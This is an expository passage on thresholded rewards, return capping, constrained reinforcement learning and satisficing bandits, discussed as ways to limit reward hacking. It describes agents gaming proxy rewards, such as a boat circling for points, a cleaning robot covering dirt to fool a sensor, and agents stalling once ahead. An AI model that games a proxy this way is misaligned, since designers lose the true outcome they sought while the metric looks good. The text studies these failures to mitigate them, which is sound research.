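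McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, studied games with a time limit, such as robot soccer. In a thresholded-rewards problem, the agent collects points for a fixed number of steps, h. At the end, a threshold function f converts the total into the reward the agent tries to maximise. In soccer, the total is the difference between the two teams' scores, and f gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

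The solution is to enlarge the state. Besides the original state s, it includes the number of steps left, t, and the points so far, x. All rewards before the end are zero, which turns the task into an ordinary decision problem. Value iteration, a standard method that computes the value of every state from the values of its successors, then solves it backwards from the final whistle:

V(s, 0, x) = f(x)

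V(s, t, x) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′, t − 1, x + R(s′))

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. T is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and R is the number of points s′ brings.

Consider a simple game that a team wins if it finishes with a lead of at least 1, so that f is 1 for such a lead and 0 otherwise. There is only one state apart from the score and the clock, and the team has three options at each step. Attacking changes the lead by +1, 0 or −1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Going all-out changes it by +1 or −1 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. Holding changes nothing. The mean gains are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so an agent that maximises expected points always attacks. With one step left, the probabilities of winning are:

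| Lead | Attack | All-out | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | **0.55** | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | **1** |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team that leads by 1 should hold, because any other option puts the win at risk. A team that is level should go all-out, even though this gains only half as many points on average as attacking, because a draw is worth no more than a defeat here. For a team that leads by 2 or trails by 1, the choice makes no difference.

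The best value in each row is used to calculate the values for the step before. With two steps left and the score level, attacking wins with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.61, whereas going all-out or holding wins with probability 0.55. So when the score is level, the best action is to attack with two steps left and to go all-out with one. A policy that ignores both the score and the clock can win at most about 45 percent of these two-step games. The best policy wins 61 percent, but its average final lead is 0.22, compared with 0.4 for a team that always attacks.

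McMillen and Veloso found the same pattern over longer games. In their simplified soccer match of 120 steps, a balanced play gives each team a 5 percent chance of scoring at each step. An offensive play raises the team's chance to 25 percent and its opponents' to 50 percent, and a defensive play lowers them to 1 and 2 percent. The balanced play has the best average goal difference, and a team that always uses it wins 44.2 percent of matches and loses the same share. The optimal policy attacks when behind and defends when ahead, and it switches to these plays at smaller score differences as time runs out. It wins about 50 percent of matches and loses about 35 percent.

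Another test used 5,000 random variants in which every play gave the opponents the better chance of scoring. The probability of winning minus the probability of losing averaged −0.066 for policies that maximised goal difference and 0.197 for policies that took the threshold into account.

The number of enlarged states is a much larger problem, because it grows with the square of the game's length. The three-state soccer model needs 43,200 enlarged states for 120 steps. One of McMillen and Veloso's shortcuts is to ignore the threshold until near the end. In a sample of 60 games, an agent that ignored it until the last 80 steps needed fewer than half as many states and kept about 95 percent of the optimal score. Ignoring the threshold for much of the game can therefore lower the score only slightly, as long as the policy starts to account for it in time.

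### Stalling when ahead

The hold option in the small game is a form of stalling. The earlier examples of stalling were caused by a flaw in the reward for each step, but here the points are sound and the threshold itself makes stalling the best policy. That is good play if the designer wants to win. But if the points stand for something useful, such as parcels delivered, the threshold gives an agent just above the target a reason to stop working and avoid all risk.

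McMillen (2009), in *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems*, measured the trade-off between scoring and conceding goals with real four-legged robots. A team of three used either a balanced play or an all-defence play, in twelve ten-minute games each, against opponents who always used the balanced one. The balanced team scored 35 goals and conceded 42, while the defensive team scored none and conceded 22. From the times between goals, McMillen computed a policy that switches to all-out defence as soon as the team takes the lead, regardless of the margin or the time left. Its expected probability of winning is about 6 percentage points higher than that of losing, although both plays conceded more goals than they scored. McMillen could not test the policy extensively on the robots, three of which broke during the experiments.

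The opposite danger appears when a team is behind. An agent that maximises its probability of success has a reason to gamble when it is close to missing its threshold, because a large failure counts the same as a small one. Under a cap, the size of the shortfall still matters. In the small game, a team that is level with one step left would hold rather than go all-out if the cap were 0.

Once the threshold is safely met or out of reach, every action has the same value, so the agent's behaviour comes from chance or from habits learned elsewhere. McMillen labels the region where the threshold is safely met "Don't Care" in the diagrams of optimal policies.

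For example, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, choose moves only by the probability of winning, regardless of the margin or the length of the game. In a Hex position described in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), AlphaZero was close to winning and rated every available move above 0.99. It sometimes played a move that did nothing useful instead of the one that led to the quickest win. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) reports that a series of slack moves can occasionally reduce a program's advantage until the result changes. An estimated value of 0.99 doesn't guarantee a win, and small errors in the estimates can hide real differences between moves.

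*SAI* (2019) measured the effect in Go on a small board. It compared Leela Zero, an open program that maximises its probability of winning, with SAI, a program that also aims for a high score. Two strong amateur players examined 20 games won by each program against the same weak opponent, without knowing which program had played. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 90 percent of SAI's games, compared with 55 percent of Leela Zero's. Leela Zero still won more games overall.

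Rewarding the margin directly would create another problem. An earlier paper on the program, *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), explains that a small chance of a huge win could then outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. For example, if every loss is by half a point, a 10 percent chance of winning by 60 points averages 5.55 points, while a 90 percent chance of winning by half a point averages 0.4.

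Designers have therefore combined a threshold with a small reward for the margin. KataGo, the Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), adds to the value of a win or loss a score bonus that levels off far from the expected score. This encourages the program to gain a few likely points but not to pursue an unlikely large win. McMillen tested a simpler combination in a simulated capture-the-flag game: a win by n points is worth k + n − 1, a draw is worth 0 and a loss is worth −k. Against a balanced opponent, setting k to 1 raised the average winning margin from 1.34 to 1.76 points, but cut the difference between the probabilities of winning and losing from 0.131 to 0.022. With k at 10, the difference stayed at 0.131 and the margin hardly changed. But against an opponent that attacked heavily, the same setting raised the margin from 2.42 to 3.13 and lowered the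 difference only from 0.629 to 0.616.

These bonuses work in Go and capture the flag because a higher score is a better result. With a faulty proxy, they bring back the original incentive to maximise it. Among policies that reach the threshold equally often, even a tiny bonus for surplus points favours the one with the highest proxy return, which in the boat example is the policy of circling.

### Learning to reach a threshold

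McMillen and Veloso's method requires a model of the game. More recent methods use the same enlarged state but learn from experience. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, replaces the points so far with the return still needed, ρ. If all rewards are non-negative and there is no discounting, the highest achievable probability of success after action a is

q(s, a, ρ) = Σ P(s′, r | s, a) max q(s′, a′, ρ − r)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and rewards r, and the maximum over next actions a′. When ρ reaches zero, q is 1 and the training episode ends. Any standard algorithm can then learn q as if it were an ordinary return with a single reward of 1 for success. Farhi's learning rule also multiplies the next value by γ. If γ is below 1, the result is no longer exactly a probability, because a success counts for less the longer it takes. This gives the agent a reason to reach the threshold promptly.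 What the agent does afterwards is a separate matter, since training stops at that point.

Farhi applies the method to choosing a route. Suppose one road takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 60 minutes otherwise, and another always takes 28. The first is faster on average, at 24 minutes. A driver with 30 minutes to get there should take the second, which guarantees arriving on time, but a driver with 25 minutes should take the first.

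Plotting the best success probability against the threshold shows what Farhi calls the price of reliability, the probability of success that a designer gives up by raising the threshold. In the boat example, the curve is flat at 0.99 up to 30 points, so raising the threshold from 10 to 30 appears to have no downside. The curve combines the best policies for each threshold, but the designer couldn't tell from it that the boat gets these results by circling.

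To implement a cap, a designer can change the reward at each step. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, replace each reward by the increase in the capped total. With Gₜ for the points up to step t, the new reward is

min(Gₜ, τ) − min(Gₜ₋₁, τ)

If the boat hits targets worth 4 points each and the cap is 10, the rewards become 4, 4, 2 and then 0. The state again includes the total so far, because the reward for hitting a target depends on it.

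Mead and colleagues use the cap to make agents cautious, not to prevent reward hacking. Their aim is to maximise the average return of the worst share α of episodes, a measure known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Existing methods learn only from those episodes, so if α is 5 percent they discard 95 percent of the data. Capping keeps every episode. Set the cap at the return that separates the worst share α from the rest under the best policy for CVaR. The capped mean of any policy is then at most

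α × CVaR + (1 − α) × τ

and the best policy for CVaR reaches this bound. Maximising the capped mean therefore maximises CVaR too. One of their tests is a betting game in which an agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80 percent chance of winning. Staking everything every time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but leaves the agent with nothing in 74 percent of games. With a cap of, say, 20 tokens, this strategy has a capped mean of only 5.2, and never betting would give 16.

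The link with CVaR helps explain why the boat circles under a cap. A cap makes an agent more averse to the risk of low proxy returns, and circling is less risky than racing. This does not make the agent cautious about the true objective.

Ávila Pires and colleagues treat all objectives that average a function of the return within one framework. Their enlarged state contains a number called the stock, which combines the rewards so far with a starting value that represents the target. With discounting, the return still needed changes as

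ρ′ = (ρ − r)/γ

so that an agent needing 10 points that receives 4, with γ at 0.9, next needs 6.67. The division makes up for the lower weight of later rewards. Because the target is part of the state, a single trained agent can aim for different returns. To make it collect three apples instead of two, a designer only changes the starting stock.

They tested this in the video game Pong by training an agent to minimise the absolute distance from a target score. The agent had to score points for positive targets and concede them for negative ones. For targets of 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4, its average discounted scores were 1.90, 0.88, −1.03, −2.06 and −3.97. For a target of 4 it averaged only 2.26, probably because it had seen too few high-scoring games. The agent's success depended on relabelling recorded play with many different targets, so that it could learn from each rally what to do at scores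 it had rarely experienced. These results show that an agent can learn to stop at a set score. Because the score in Pong is the task itself, they don't show whether an agent would reach its target in the intended way.

The experiments also produced new kinds of delay. In one small grid world with a discount factor of one half, an agent with a low target waited to collect a reward until discounting had reduced it to match the target. In a related theoretical example, an agent can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. If the objective is the probability of a return above zero and there is no time limit, waiting one more step never lowers that probability. Waiting can therefore count as optimal at every step, so the agent may never collect the reward.

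A time limit or a penalty for each step would prevent this, but the penalty needs careful weighting. In another grid world, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent to finish quickly while penalising any shortfall below a minimum return. With a minimum of 1, the best policy needs at most 8 steps. The trained agent took 11.6 steps on average and collected a return of 1.41. When the weight on the shortfall was ten times higher, it collected 3.38. A plausible explanation is that the higher weight magnified small errors in the predicted shortfall, so the agent kept collecting to guard against falling short. A threshold does not reliably limit an agent that is uncertain whether it has reached that threshold.

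Agents also behaved erratically once a target was out of reach. In one test, the objective counted only the part of the return above a high target, and an unlucky first reward could make that target unattainable. All actions then had a value of zero, so the agent moved at random for the rest of the episode.

### Counting points after training

An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it is learning. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose policy depends on the reward accumulated so far also needs rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. A video game can easily supply them. For a robot, the reward during training may come from thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors or a simulator's internal variables, which may not be available where the robot works. If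 the equipment that measures reward fails, the robot can no longer follow its policy, even if it can still see its surroundings. The agent doesn't need rewards after deployment if the current state already determines the accumulated reward, as it does when rewards come only at the end of an episode.

A designer can train a model to predict the missing rewards, but an agent can't always tell from an average prediction whether it has reached its target. Suppose an agent with a target of 10 receives either 0 or 10 points at the first step, with equal probability. The model predicts 5 in both cases, so the agent doesn't know whether to collect another 10. Vamplew and Foale give an example with two goals in which an agent that sees its actual rewards achieves a utility of 4 every time. The same policy averages 2 when it has to rely on predictions. A different policy, which avoids the uncertain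 reward, achieves 3 without seeing any rewards. They therefore recommend using the predicted rewards during training as well, so that the agent learns a policy suited to the information it will have afterwards.

The enlarged state can also slow learning. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that the usual construction for CVaR makes rewards sparse, so it is harder to tell which earlier actions led to the result. The small winning game is an extreme case, because every reward before the final step is zero. Mead and colleagues' step-by-step version of the cap avoids the problem below the threshold, where each point still earns an immediate reward.

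## Constrained reinforcement learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one quantity while keeping others above or below set thresholds. Researchers developed most of these methods for safety, for example to stop robots from hitting obstacles. Whether they also help against reward hacking depends on which quantities the designer limits and which one the agent maximises.

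### One objective and several limits

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds one or more costs to an ordinary environment. A cost is a number that the agent receives at each step along with the reward, such as 1 for touching a hazard and 0 otherwise. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy and J_Cₖ(π) is its expected total for cost k, the problem is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

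where dₖ is the limit on cost k. A floor fits the same form, because keeping a quantity above τ is the same as keeping its negative below −τ. Like a floor on the mean return, these limits apply only to averages over episodes.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to combine the objective and the limits in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λₖ (J_Cₖ(π) − dₖ)

Each λₖ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight of zero or more that works like a price on cost k. The solution is the policy with the highest value of L after the multipliers have made L as low as possible:

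max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of L(π, λ)

If a policy exceeds a limit, raising that limit's multiplier lowers L without bound. If it stays within every limit, the lowest possible L is J_R. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those that stay within every limit.

For any fixed multipliers, the limits dₖ only shift L by a constant. The agent then has an ordinary learning problem with the weighted reward

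R(s, a) − Σ λₖ Cₖ(s, a)

and any standard algorithm can work on it.

### One training loop

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the reward and every cost.
2. The learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the weighted reward, while the multipliers stay fixed.
3. The algorithm compares each average cost with its limit and adjusts the multiplier:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η (J_Cₖ − dₖ))

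The step size η sets how fast the multipliers change. A multiplier rises while its cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) update the policy every 200 steps. They update the multipliers every 2,000 steps, using only data from those steps. When they updated the multipliers very often on older data, much of it from earlier policies, the multipliers overshot. They also learn a separate value estimate for each cost, so that changing a multiplier doesn't make the estimates wrong.

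The boat example shows the loop at work. A lap of racing has a proxy reward of 10 and a lap of circling has 12, while their true values are 10 and 2. Suppose the designer can detect circling, gives it a cost of 1 per lap, and sets a limit of 0.1, or one lap in ten. The weighted reward is then 10 for racing and 12 − λ for circling. If η is 0.6 and the agent finds the best policy in every round, training goes like this:

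| Round | Multiplier | Best choice | Average cost | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Circle | 1 | +0.54 |
| 2 | 0.54 | Circle | 1 | +0.54 |
| 3 | 1.08 | Circle | 1 | +0.54 |
| 4 | 1.62 | Circle | 1 | +0.54 |
| 5 | 2.16 | Race | 0 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 2.10 | Race | 0 | −0.06 |
| 7 | 2.04 | Race | 0 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 1.98 | Circle | 1 | +0.54 |

From then on, the boat repeatedly races for nine rounds and then circles for one. Over many rounds it circles exactly as often as the limit allows, but in any single round it circles either the whole time or not at all.

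### Why the best policy may have to be random

The best policy under this limit is to race on 90 percent of laps and circle on the other 10 percent, chosen at random, for an average proxy reward of 10.2. A deterministic policy that sees only the current state has to do the same thing on every lap, and the best one within the limit always races, for 10. An ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic policy among its best, but a constrained one may not. (A boat that counted its laps could get the same result without randomness by circling on every tenth.)

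The optimal policy also hacks 10 percent of the time, the most the constraint allows, because the agent still maximises the proxy and hacking increases it. Its true return is 9.2 per lap, compared with 10 for a boat that always races.

The right multiplier alone doesn't determine how the agent behaves. At λ = 2, racing and circling have the same weighted reward, so every mixture of the two is equally good, including circling on every lap. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but only an equal mix leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

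*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a guard who moves between a centre and two posts. From the centre the guard can go to either post, and from a post the guard can stay or return to the centre. The guard must spend at least a third of the time at each post and otherwise as much time as possible at the centre. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three places ensures that an agent learns this policy.

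They also prove that if the multipliers keep changing while the agent acts, its behaviour meets every constraint in the long run and its return is close to the best possible. The result covers the whole sequence of policies, so a designer can't stop at some round and rely on that round's policy. They therefore make the multipliers part of the state and keep updating them after training. This means the agent has to keep measuring the constrained quantities once it is in use, the same difficulty Vamplew and Foale described for agents that track their accumulated reward.

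Random policies can also be hard to justify to the people they affect. The blog post mentions problems of accountability, reproducibility and explanation, for example when chance decides what each visitor to a website sees. But finding a good policy is much harder if it must be deterministic. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

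### Why multipliers oscillate

Neural-network policies usually change gradually, so the boat's sudden switches become slower swings in cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these swings using control engineering. The standard update sets the multiplier by adding up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above its limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and then pushes the cost far below. The multiplier then falls until the cost has climbed back to the limit, and by then it is too low to stop the cost from rising further.

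They saw such swings, or a slow recovery from an overshoot, in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which hazards often lie on the way to the goal. Their solution adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_I × past violations + K_P × current violation + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The K_P term responds to a violation at once and disappears when the violation ends. The K_D term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. In the experiments, the K_P term removed most of the oscillation while returns stayed high. A large K_I also removed it, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and returns fell.

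The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls oscillation a serious issue, and Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that Lagrangian methods often enforce constraints only weakly. If the cost measures reward hacking, training passes through both policies that hack too much and policies that are too cautious. A designer therefore needs to measure the costs of the policy they intend to use, because a good average over training is weak evidence about that policy.

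### When no policy meets the constraints

If no policy can meet a limit, the multiplier keeps growing because the violation never ends. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that had to move around without touching the ground. They kept this impossible limit for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with an achievable one for another 2.5 million. The multiplier grew until the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed.

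They prevented the collapse by normalising the multipliers, so that the weights on the reward and on all the constraints add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σ exp(zⱼ))

The algorithm now adjusts the numbers zₖ while keeping a₀ constant, and the main reward gets the remaining weight. This keeps training stable, but it can't help the policy meet an impossible limit. With a single constraint, once z is 5 higher than a₀, the constraint has 99.3 percent of the weight and the reward has 0.7 percent.

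A designer who has only one floor can test in advance whether it is feasible by maximising the constrained quantity on its own and seeing whether it reaches the threshold, as the blog post explains. If that quantity is the proxy reward, however, the test requires training the maximiser that the designer wanted to avoid. The designer can skip the test if any known policy already meets the floor.

### A limit on cost or a floor under reward

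So far the agent has maximised the proxy reward within a limit on cost:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The alternative is to swap the two, so that the agent minimises the cost and the proxy reward only has to reach a floor:

minimise J_C(π) subject to J_R(π) ≥ τ

A cost limit leaves the agent with an incentive to earn every extra point of proxy reward, while a floor removes any direct incentive to score above τ.

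Suppose a lap of racing takes 5 units of energy, a lap of circling takes 8 and idling takes none. If the designer limits energy to 8 units per lap to protect the battery, the boat circles on every lap and collects 12 points each time. If the designer instead asks for at least 10 points per lap with as little energy as possible, the boat races, because racing takes 5 units per lap, while averaging 10 points by circling on five laps out of six and idling on the sixth would take 6.7.

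An energy limit of 5 would also have made the boat race, so with the right numbers both designs can produce the same policy. But an agent under an energy limit uses any spare energy to earn more proxy reward, while an agent with a floor on proxy reward gives up any reward above the floor to save energy.

As with an exact mean, the agent may still reach a floor by mixing a hack with other behaviour. If circling took only 4 units, the agent could average 10 points with the fewest units by circling on five laps out of six and idling on the sixth, which would take an average of 3.3 units per lap.

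Cost limits are the more common design. The controller in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises its task reward while keeping average power within a budget in watts. *IR³* (2026) proposes a similar limit for language models, capping an estimate of how much reward comes from hacking.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, use a floor. They noticed that robots trained to maximise reward often switch their motors rapidly between extremes, which wastes energy and wears out the machine. They therefore minimise effort while requiring a minimum return, and the agent maximises

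λ (J_R(π) − τ) − J_C(π)

Here the multiplier is a weight on the proxy reward. It rises while the return is below the floor and falls while the return is above it. If it reaches zero, the agent only minimises the cost. If no policy could reach the floor, the multiplier would rise without limit, and the agent would go back to maximising the proxy.

In one test, a simulated humanoid had to stand, with a maximum reward of 1 per step and a required minimum of 0.9. It averaged 0.961, almost the same as the 0.964 of an agent that only maximised reward, but its measure of effort was 5.6 rather than 37.2. When the task was to walk, its reward in the second half of each episode was 0.903, compared with 0.984 for the maximiser. Walking more slowly saves effort but standing badly doesn't, so an agent with a required minimum gives up reward above it only when doing so reduces effort.

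Bohez and colleagues also compared the floor with a cap on the reward at each step, combined with a fixed penalty for power use. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for its forward speed, and the target was 0.5 metres per second:

| Method | Speed relative to target (m/s) | Average penalty (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, penalty weight 0.003 | −0.50 | 61 |
| Cap, penalty weight 0.001 | +0.13 | 251 |
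| Cap, penalty weight 0.0003 | +0.13 | 333 |
| Cap, penalty weight 0.0001 | +0.26 | 808 |
| Floor with adaptive multiplier | **+0.05** | **143** |

With the heaviest penalty, the capped robot stood still. With lighter penalties, it went faster than necessary, partly because the margin made it less likely to drop briefly below the target. Without a cap, the robot either stood still or ran at about 1.25 metres per second.

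With a single multiplier, the robot swung between moving too slowly and too fast. Bohez and colleagues fixed this by training a neural network to give a different multiplier for each state, which also made the speed floor apply throughout the run rather than only on average. As in the Pong experiments, the reward measured the task itself, so the results don't test whether a floor prevents reward hacking.

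Once the agent meets a floor on one reward, optimisation also shifts to its other objectives. In another experiment, a real robot arm had to keep a cube visible to a camera at least 95 percent of the time while moving it to a target position. Early in training, all the weight was on visibility, but later about 80 percent was on reaching the target. If the measure of reaching the target had been faulty, the agent would have had the usual incentive to exploit it.

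*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) removes the objective altogether. It sets the reward to zero and describes the task only through constraints, so a policy that meets them all has nothing left to maximise. This is close to Simon's idea of accepting any satisfactory option. The paper's robot, which has six wheeled legs that extend and retract, had to stand up from a random pose. The constraints required its legs to end within 0.001 radians and 1 millimetre of the target pose, and its body to end level. The robot also had to avoid falling over, touching the floor with its body, or swinging its legs too fast.

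In simulation, the robot reached the upright pose, while agents trained on five hand-written rewards did not. The policy also worked on the real robot without further training. Ishihara and colleagues leave open whether another reward function could work.

Several of their limits are zero, such as the limit on the probability of falling. The average cost can't be below such a limit, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that some policy keeps every average cost strictly below its limit.

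### Thresholds as event frequencies

Designers have to set a limit for each cost, and a sensible total is hard to guess when the cost is arbitrary. Roy and colleagues, who worked with the game company Ubisoft, make this easier by counting events. Each cost is 1 if an event happens at a time step and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of steps on which it happens. A limit of 0.01 on standing in lava lets the character be in lava on at most 1 percent of steps.

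To require the opposite behaviour, the designer inverts the event, for example from "looking at the marker" to "not looking at the marker". Every constraint then stays a penalty instead of becoming a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly by prolonging the episode. A frequency limit can still reward delay, because a 1% limit allows ten steps in lava in a 1,000-step episode but only one in a 100-step episode.

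Their main test was a small arena in which a game character had to reach a green tile. To show why fixed penalties are hard to use, Roy and colleagues first tried to set the penalty weights by trial and error. The character had to look at a marker 90 percent of the time, stay out of lava 99 percent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 percent of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and trained a separate agent for every combination:

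| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Each agent trained for 3 million steps, so the largest search used about a billion steps without finding a good policy. A finer grid might have found one, but it would have needed more agents.

Agents with adaptive multipliers solved the task under each of five requirements separately. The other two requirements were to stay on the ground at least 60 percent of the time and to exceed a speed limit at most 1 percent of the time. When all five applied at once, the agent learned to meet them but failed at the task entirely. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without violating a requirement. The normalised multipliers made this worse because the constraints left very little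 weight for the main reward.

Roy and colleagues solved this with a success constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in at least 99 percent of episodes. The agent then learned to do the task while respecting all five limits. It learned faster when they also used the constraint's multiplier to weight the main reward, which includes small rewards for getting closer to the goal. This weight rose while the agent was failing too often, which increased the reward for progress.

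These agents trained for 10 million steps, more than three times as long as each agent in the grid search, so the comparison isn't entirely equal. The method also worked with four limits on behaviour and an 80 percent success threshold on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and tunnels, although training took up to 50 million steps.

The success constraint sets a minimum level of performance on the task itself, which is possible here because the game can check whether the character has reached the tile. The agent still maximises the main reward, and it would gain nothing by hacking that reward. The experiments show that thresholds are a practical way to specify several side requirements, but that an agent may satisfy all of them by doing nothing useful.

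### A robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a cost penalty on a reward that an agent can hack. A robot moves on a grid of 25 squares, where four are dirty and one holds a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts squares that look clean. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

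The robot can exploit the sensor in two ways: it can cover dirt, or it can pick dirt up and never deliver it. Osei defines a cost of 1 for each act of covering and a further 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt then has one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Gain in proxy | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
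| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Still on board at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the gain in proxy equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up all the dirt gives an identity that holds for any policy in any episode:

proxy = true + cost

If something prevents the total cost from exceeding K, then

true ≥ proxy − K

This bound holds in every episode, whereas an ordinary CMDP constrains only averages. The bound alone doesn't require any cleaning, because a robot that does nothing has zero proxy gain, zero true reward and zero cost. Adding a floor τ on the proxy gain guarantees a true reward of at least τ − K. With a floor of 4 and a cap of 0, the robot would have to deliver all the dirt.

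Osei trained one agent on the proxy alone, with a small extra reward for moving towards dirt or the bin. In its final run, the agent covered two units of dirt and delivered none. Osei trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for each unit of cost. It covered none and delivered two units, earning a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4, compared with 0 for the first agent. Both agents had a sensor reading of 23 out of 24.

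The experiment did not test the bound, because it fixed the penalty at 2 throughout training, with no threshold on the cost and no multiplier to adjust. The penalised agent also had the advantage of training for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstration episodes in which a hand-written policy delivered the dirt. Osei introduces the demonstrations as part of the fix but does not say whether the baseline agent had any.

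The demonstrations probably mattered a great deal. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and its true reward fell back towards the baseline. With the penalty, the agent gains 1 and loses 2 by covering, but it still has to learn the long sequence of moves needed for a delivery.

Some of the reported figures also appear inconsistent. The penalised agent covered nothing but had a total cost of 1, so it must have ended the episode with dirt on board. It may have run out of time, but Osei describes the policy as free of abandonment. The baseline's final reading of 23 implies a gain of 3 from the initial 20 clean squares, but the check of the identity lists a gain of 2. Both agents trained and ran on a single layout, so the experiment gives no evidence about other rooms.

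The identity also shows how much the designer had to know. Substituting it into the penalised reward gives

proxy − 2 × cost = true − cost

With a penalty of 1, the result would be exactly the true reward. The agent was therefore training on the true objective with an added penalty for cheating, apart from discounting and the extra reward for movement. A designer who can measure this cost can subtract it to get the true reward, and no longer needs to rely on the sensor.

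In most real tasks, the designer knows only some of the exploits and can't observe all of them reliably. If this robot could also block the sensor, doing so would raise the proxy without adding true reward or cost, and the identity would no longer hold. An agent that still maximises the proxy would then have a reason to block the sensor, however strictly the designer limited covering and carrying.

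## Agents that stop searching or aim at a set return

A constrained agent still looks for the best policy its limits allow, whereas Simon's seller took the first acceptable offer and stopped looking. Several learning algorithms stop searching in the same way, mainly to save time. Others change the goal, so that the agent aims for a return of τ and a higher return counts as missing the target.

### Regret that stops growing

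The simplest setting for studying search is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm pays a noisy reward, and the agent doesn't know the arms' mean rewards in advance. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward an agent gives up by not always choosing the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's mean and μₜ is the mean of the arm chosen at step t,

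regret = Σ (μ* − μₜ)

Satisficing regret counts only the shortfalls from a threshold:

satisficing regret = Σ max(τ − μₜ, 0)

An arm above τ adds nothing to this sum, and its surplus can't make up for an earlier shortfall. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024) give the example of a cloud service that has to answer 99 percent of requests within a time limit. Any configuration that meets this target is acceptable, but users get poor service for as long as the system runs one that misses it.

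Ordinary regret has to keep growing because an agent looking for the best arm must keep checking the others, which may have given low rewards only by chance. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, start from a classic result about how often it must check. If rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², the agent must try an arm whose mean is Δ below the best at least about (2σ²/Δ²) log T times in T steps.

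An agent that only needs an arm with an average reward above a threshold τ can stop searching once it finds one. *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning* (Michel, 2024) analyses a simple algorithm that first tries every arm once. After that, it plays the arm with the highest average reward so far if that average is at least τ, and otherwise picks an arm at random.

This algorithm can lose reward in two ways. A bad arm may look good after a few lucky rewards, but each further try makes that less likely, and the probability falls exponentially with the number of tries. Or every arm may look bad, including the good ones. The agent then chooses at random, so it tries the best arm as often as any other, and soon finds out that it is good. Both kinds of mistake therefore have a finite expected total, however long the agent plays. For an arm that is Δ below the threshold, Michel bounds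 the expected satisficing regret by

Δ + 2/Δ + 2Δ/(μ* − τ)²

Suppose three arms have means of 1, 3 and 4, the variance is 1 and τ is 2. Only the first arm is below τ, so the bound is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 for any number of steps. Ordinary regret grows by at least about 2.7 log T in the long run, and that expression is about 18 for a thousand steps and 37 for a million.

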